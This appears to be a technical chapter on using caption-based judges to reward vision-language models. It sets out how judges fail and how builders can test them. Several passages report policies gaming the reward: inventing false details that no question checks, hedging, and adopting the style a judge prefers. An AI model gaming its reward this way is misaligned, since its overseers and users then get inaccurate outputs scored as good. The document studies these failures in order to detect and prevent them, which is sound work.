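A caption that reverses a truck's direction causes no visible failure. The judge still returns a score, the training reward still rises, and a test built from the same kind of caption won't reveal the error. A builder has to search for such errors deliberately, which is easier with a list of what can go wrong.

### Six errors on one shelf

In the mugs example, answer A is right (four mugs at 4.50), and answer B is wrong (five mugs at 5.40) but better written.

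A wrong answer can pass because the description omits the deciding fact. The description "a shelf with several red mugs and a price tag" doesn't contradict answer B. In training, right and wrong counts would earn about the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing about counting from photos described this way. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a caption that leaves out the ice cubes in the picture. A judge with that caption would have no grounds to reject an answer that says there is no ice.

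A judge can also mark a true detail as invented because the description omits it. Suppose answer A also mentions the striped wallpaper behind the mugs, which is in the image. A judge that treats unmentioned details as false lowers A's score. In a street photo example from *VCap*, the untrained model's caption, used as the reference, covers a flowering tree, a parked truck and three pedestrians. After training, the model's caption also mentions vents on the building. *VCap* counts the vents as a correct addition, but a text-only judge with the earlier caption could not have confirmed them. Such penalties push the policy toward leaving out true details.

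If the description is false, the judge rewards the answer that repeats the error. If the description says "five red mugs", the judge marks B's count right and A's wrong. In the reference caption of the street photo, the pedestrians walk from left to right, while in the trained model's caption they walk from right to left. A judge with only the reference would mark down the trained model's caption, whichever way the people were walking. If the describer often makes the same kind of mistake, the policy can learn it.

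The describer and the policy may make the same mistake. If both count four overlapping mugs as five, the judge gives the policy's wrong answer full marks, and training makes that answer more likely. This is harder to notice than an ordinary false description because the policy already gave the wrong answer before training, so no new behaviour appears. The risk is highest when one model is both describer and policy, as in the first round of *VCap*, where the untrained policy wrote the references.

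When a detail is missing from the description, the judge sometimes guesses it from what is typical. It might choose A because more prices end in .50 than in .40. That verdict would be right, but the same judge would fail on a tag that did show 5.40. Xing and colleagues' question filter helps against such guesses, but the filtering model had only three billion parameters, so a stronger model may still guess some of the answers. A policy trained against a judge that guesses well gains little reward by mentioning typical facts or checking whether they hold in the picture.

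Finally, the judge may have no evidence that separates the answers, and then it chooses by style. B wins for its prose, as the answer with 47 bananas did. Judges that see the image also tend to pick a winner when there should be none. Khan and colleagues edited good answers, and some of the edits, such as paraphrases, turned out to be harmless. When the four judges compared the original with a harmless edit, they still chose the original alone in 77% to 88% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. Training teaches the policy to write in the style the judge prefers, because the policy can change its style on every question, including those it can't answer.

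### What training has been seen to do

Researchers have observed policies adding false detail. Tang and colleagues found that, late in training with a reward for answering questions, the reward kept rising while the correctness of captions fell markedly. They also compared CapRL, a captioning model that Xing and colleagues trained with such a reward, with the model it started from. A model with access to the image checked the claims in each caption. The average correctness score was 67.8% for the starting model and 66.9% for CapRL, which scored lower on seven collections of images and higher on two.

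Tang and colleagues' explanation of the cause is an inference. They suggest that captions earn the reward by covering the questions while adding false details that no question checks. This fits how the reward works, but the effect is small and their ablation gave mixed results. When they trained a 2B model with only the question-answering reward, correctness fell from 82.3% to 81.9% on images of text and rose from 64.5% to 65.8% on charts.

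Policies that avoid detail are better documented. When the same 2B model was rewarded only for correct claims, its captions of images of text became slightly more accurate, at 83.6%, but the share of questions a text-only model could answer from them fell from 50.2% to 40.5%. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports a similar loss for models trained on a single overall score. Their captions' score for correct object counts fell from 44.1 to 37.0 when the judge had a reference caption, and to 31.1 when it did not.

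A policy can also avoid being wrong by being vague. When *ClaimDiff-RL* removed a penalty for hedging, phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words. The judges in all these experiments had the image. A text-only judge that also penalises true details missing from its description should push a policy further towards short, vague answers, but this is also an inference.

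The evidence that policies learn to write what captions usually contain is indirect. LLaVA-Hound's lead was much larger on tests made from GPT-4V's captions than on older benchmarks, and policies in *BalCapRL* matched their references more freely without a reward for supported claims. Neither result distinguishes imitating captions from getting better at seeing. If a policy answered every question about a shelf with "several mugs", a judge with equally vague captions would have no basis for marking the answer down.

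### Swapping in another image's description

To find out whether the judge uses the description at all, a builder can score the same answers again with the description of a different image. If the scores hardly fall, the judge is basing them on something else. The builder should first remove any questions that don't depend on the image.

The result of swapping descriptions depends on which photo the new description comes from. Suppose 200 correct answers average 4.2 out of 5 with their own descriptions and 2.1 with the description of a random photo, such as a beach. The judge clearly gives lower scores when the topic is wrong. If the average is 3.9 with the description of a similar photo, such as another shelf that holds five mugs at 5.40, the judge is using the topic but little of the detail. A person should check that each answer is wrong for the similar photo.

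The same test can be used during training. If a policy's average score rises from 3.0 to 4.0 with the right descriptions and from 1.5 to 2.4 with random ones, 0.9 of the one-point gain did not depend on which image the policy was describing. The policy has probably learned a style or a set of stock phrases that the judge scores highly.

### Planting false facts

To measure whether a judge detects one type of error, a test builder takes answers that people have checked against the image and changes a single fact in each, such as "four mugs" to "five mugs", while keeping the length and style the same. The judge scores both versions, and the builder counts how often the altered one scores lower.

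Khan and colleagues planted other types of error that could also be tested, such as swapping an object for a similar one, moving a book from under a table to on top of it, or removing an important detail. Their reviewers dropped errors that were too obvious. Such errors would make a judge look better than it is.

Suppose a builder plants 100 counting errors and the judge catches 62. The 95% margin of error is

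1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.095

so the true rate lies between about 52% and 72%. That is enough to show that the judge misses many counting errors, but a second judge that caught 70 would not be clearly better. Four times as many cases would halve the margin. A total over mixed types of error would be less useful, because a judge that catches nearly every changed colour can hide one that misses most counts.

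The builder should also break down the 62 caught errors by whether the description gives the count. Suppose it does for 70 of the photos, and the judge catches 60 of those errors but only two of the errors for the other 30. The judge does well when it has the count, so the builder should improve the descriptions before looking for a better judge.

Harmless edits, such as paraphrases, serve as a control. If the judge also lowers the score for 20 of 100 paraphrases, some of its 62 detections in 100 answers with errors are probably reactions to the change in wording. Assuming the same false-alarm rate for the answers with errors, the judge actually detects about (0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 53%, of the errors.

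Khan and colleagues' image-reading judges chose the original over an answer with a real error in 77% to 88% of comparisons, and chose it over a harmless edit almost exactly as often. Much of their apparent skill at comparing answers may therefore be a preference for the unedited text. The harmless edits began as attempted errors, though, so some may still have been slightly worse than the originals.

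The wording of the reference also affects how many errors a judge misses. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 15.1% of errors when the reference was the original answer and 18.8% when Khan and colleagues replaced it with a newly written one. Writing the correct answers from the same descriptions the judge uses will make the test too easy, because the answers will share wording with the descriptions.

### Reviewing disagreements

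When people review cases where a text-only judge and an image-reading judge disagree, they should record which judge was right and which of the six errors they found. Missing facts and false captions, for example, need different fixes.

The image-reading judge should not be the describer or a closely related model. Two image-reading judges can also disagree. *ClaimDiff-RL* had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 count the false claims in the same captions, with a human caption for comparison. The rank correlation between their counts was 0.65 for captions the model wrote before reinforcement learning and about 0.45 for those it wrote after. The paper suggests that the remaining errors were subtler. A review at the start of training will therefore not stay valid for long.

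The three tests expose different errors:

| Error | Swapped description | Planted false fact | Review of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact missing | Score stays high after a similar swap | Judge misses that type of fact | Finds it |
| True detail marked as invented | Doesn't find it | Finds it only if the builder adds true details as well | Finds it |
| False description | Doesn't find it | Score rises when the planted error matches the description | Finds it if the other judge reads the image correctly |
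| Mistake shared by describer and policy | Doesn't find it | Same, if people checked the original answers | Finds it only if the other judge doesn't share the mistake |
| Gap filled with what is usual | Score stays high | Judge misses false facts that are typical | Finds it |
| Style decides | Verdict stays the same | Harmless edits change the verdict | Finds it |

### How much an error costs

A judge can notice an error and still lower the score too little. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models penalise four types of error in image descriptions. They wrote a correct Chinese description for each of a set of photos of people, then made four false versions, each with one character changed so that the person's age, gender, type of clothing or clothing colour was wrong.

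Twenty-five students rated the false descriptions from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more severe errors. They saw the photo for half of the descriptions and only the correct description for the other half. Excluding a practice photo, there were eight photos, with 32 false descriptions in each condition. GPT-4o and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, did the same task in both conditions. Two text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, worked from the correct descriptions.

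The table gives average scores, calculated from the study's statistical estimates.

| Error | People, correct description | People, photo | GPT-4o, correct description | GPT-4o, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 26 | 25 | 70 | 37 |
| Clothing colour | 38 | 33 | 79 | 48 |
| Age | 51 | 53 | 78 | 46 |
| Type of clothing | 59 | 53 | 87 | 59 |

Seeing the photo made people about six points harsher on wrong colours and types of clothing. It made no significant difference to their scores for age and gender, and the order of severity stayed the same. People's text-only ratings may therefore understate how bad a wrong colour looks to someone who can see the photo.

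The photo changed GPT-4o's scores far more, lowering them by 28 to 34 points for every type of error. Part of this may come from the prompts, because the one used with the correct description included an instruction to consider how close the two texts were in meaning. Texts that differ by one character are very close. A text-only judge that gives 79 to a description with the wrong colour has probably detected the error, but a fixed pass mark of 60 would let the description through.

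The models also ranked the errors differently from people. People gave wrong colours much lower scores than wrong ages, but GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models scored the two about the same. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the human brain processes colour in a special way that the models lack. Their experiment doesn't test this, and the models may instead have learned from text in which colours rarely matter much. When Doubao had the correct description, it ranked the errors in the same order as people did, but separated them less clearly.

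Sun and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was the best evaluator overall, although it never received an image. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those of people who saw the photo, against 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for Doubao when they were given the photo. The ordinary correlations, which also take account of the size of the differences, were closer, at 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Doubao. With 32 descriptions, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

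The study is encouraging for text-only judging under ideal conditions, where a person wrote every reference and each one contained the fact that the error changed. A model's caption would sometimes omit the colour, leaving the judge nothing to compare the answer's colour with.

### Sending gaps to a judge that sees the image

The simplest remedy is to let the text-only judge reply "cannot tell" and to send those cases to an image-reading judge. In the earlier invented example, the judge reached only 78% because it guessed on the 30% of pairs whose deciding fact was missing. If it recognises every gap, and the image-reading judge is right on 80% of the pairs it receives, accuracy rises to

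0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

and the image-reading judge handles only 30% of the pairs. If the text-only judge recognises only half of the gaps, accuracy is about 83%.

Judges are often bad at recognising gaps, as the retrieval tests with justified refusals showed. A text reward model can't reply "cannot tell", and a small difference between its scores is a poor substitute, because it can give the better-written answer a large lead even when the evidence is missing. The cases that reach the second judge may also be the hardest for it, such as those with small or overlapping objects. Cases with false descriptions or shared mistakes never reach it, because the text-only judge has what looks like clear evidence.

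Dropping the "cannot tell" cases takes less work, but it removes from the training data the facts that captions tend to omit. A policy trained on the remaining pairs would get little practice at counting mugs or reading price tags.

### Checking one claim at a time

*ClaimDiff-RL* deals with omissions by using the reference caption only to suggest what to check. An image-reading judge lists the points on which the policy's caption and the reference differ, then looks at the image to decide whether the caption, the reference, both or neither is right. Each error gets a severity weight of 1 for matters of style, 1.25 for omissions or 1.6 for false claims.

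If D is the number of differences, and E_policy and E_ref are the weighted errors in the two captions, one version of the reward is

R = 1/2 − 1/2 × (E_policy − E_ref) / (1.6 × D)

with the fraction limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the reference mentions four red mugs, and the policy's caption mentions five red mugs and the striped wallpaper. The policy has one false claim (1.6) and the reference one omission (1.25), so the reward is about 0.45. If the policy gets the count right, the wallpaper is the only difference and the reward is about 0.89. The true detail that a text-only judge might have marked as invented now raises the score.

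A second version of the reward counts only the policy's errors. Training with it made captions more cautious, and their average score on a captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 to 69.3. The version that compares both captions raised the average to 71.5 and the counting score from 44.1 to 49.8. Training on a single overall score lowered the average to 67.9 with a reference and 65.8 without one.

The severity weights control a trade-off between false claims and missing facts, at least with this method. With equal weights, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. With heavier weights for severe errors (1, 1.5 and 2), captions averaged 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts.

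Three experts checked about 300 of the judge's labels and found 87% of them correct. This measures how often a reported error was real, but not how many errors the judge missed. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the references, judged the captions in training and counted the errors afterwards, so the kinds of errors it tends to miss would not show up in those counts.

The reference helps the judge find errors. When the developers removed the human captions from their evaluation, the judge found 0.97 false claims per caption instead of 1.52 in the same captions. The developers acknowledge that the judge therefore gives less attention to aspects the reference omits. The method also takes more work than giving a single score, since the judge has to write out every difference. A text-only judge could list the differences, but someone or something else would have to check them against the image.

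### Rewards that tolerate incomplete references

The formula for the errors that a reference exposes has a counterpart for omissions, which the developers of *VCap* also use to argue that an incomplete reference is good enough for training. Suppose again that an image contains N facts and the reference covers a random m of them. If the policy's caption states c facts correctly, the probability that it covers the whole reference is

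P(all covered) = c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with m factors

If an image contains 100 facts and the reference lists only five, a caption that states 80 of the 100 passes 32% of the time, and one that states 90 passes 58% of the time. The policy therefore gains by describing more of the image, even though the reference is short. If the reward measured similarity to the reference, the best caption would contain only those five facts.

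Training raised the accuracy of the captions' claims on the CapMAS benchmark from 76.3% for the original 8B model to 86.4% after two rounds, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.4. In the first round, the marks for correctness and completeness each improved the quality they measured. Without the mark for correctness, accuracy was 76.0% instead of 81.5%. Without the mark for completeness, the captions covered 55.3% of the facts on DecapBench, slightly below the untrained model's 55.6%.

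When the scorer had only the reference caption and not the image, claims were still 81.4% accurate, practically the same as when it had both. The developers argue that false statements in the references would contaminate such a reward, but there was little sign of this in the accuracy figures. Coverage fell more without the image, from 58.8% to 56.5% on DecapBench.

In the first round, an error that the model makes every time would have appeared in both the reference and the policy's caption. The scorer could still catch it from the image, but no difference between the captions would point to it. The gains probably came from errors that the model makes only some of the time.

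Longer captions also contain more claims that can be wrong. On a video benchmark, the share of questions that the captions answered correctly rose from 63.3% to 71.3% after the first round, but the share they answered incorrectly also rose, from 11.8% to 14.0%. The developers attribute this to the benchmark, which treats each extra detail as another chance to make a mistake. The increase in errors matters for a builder whose users rely on every statement in an answer.
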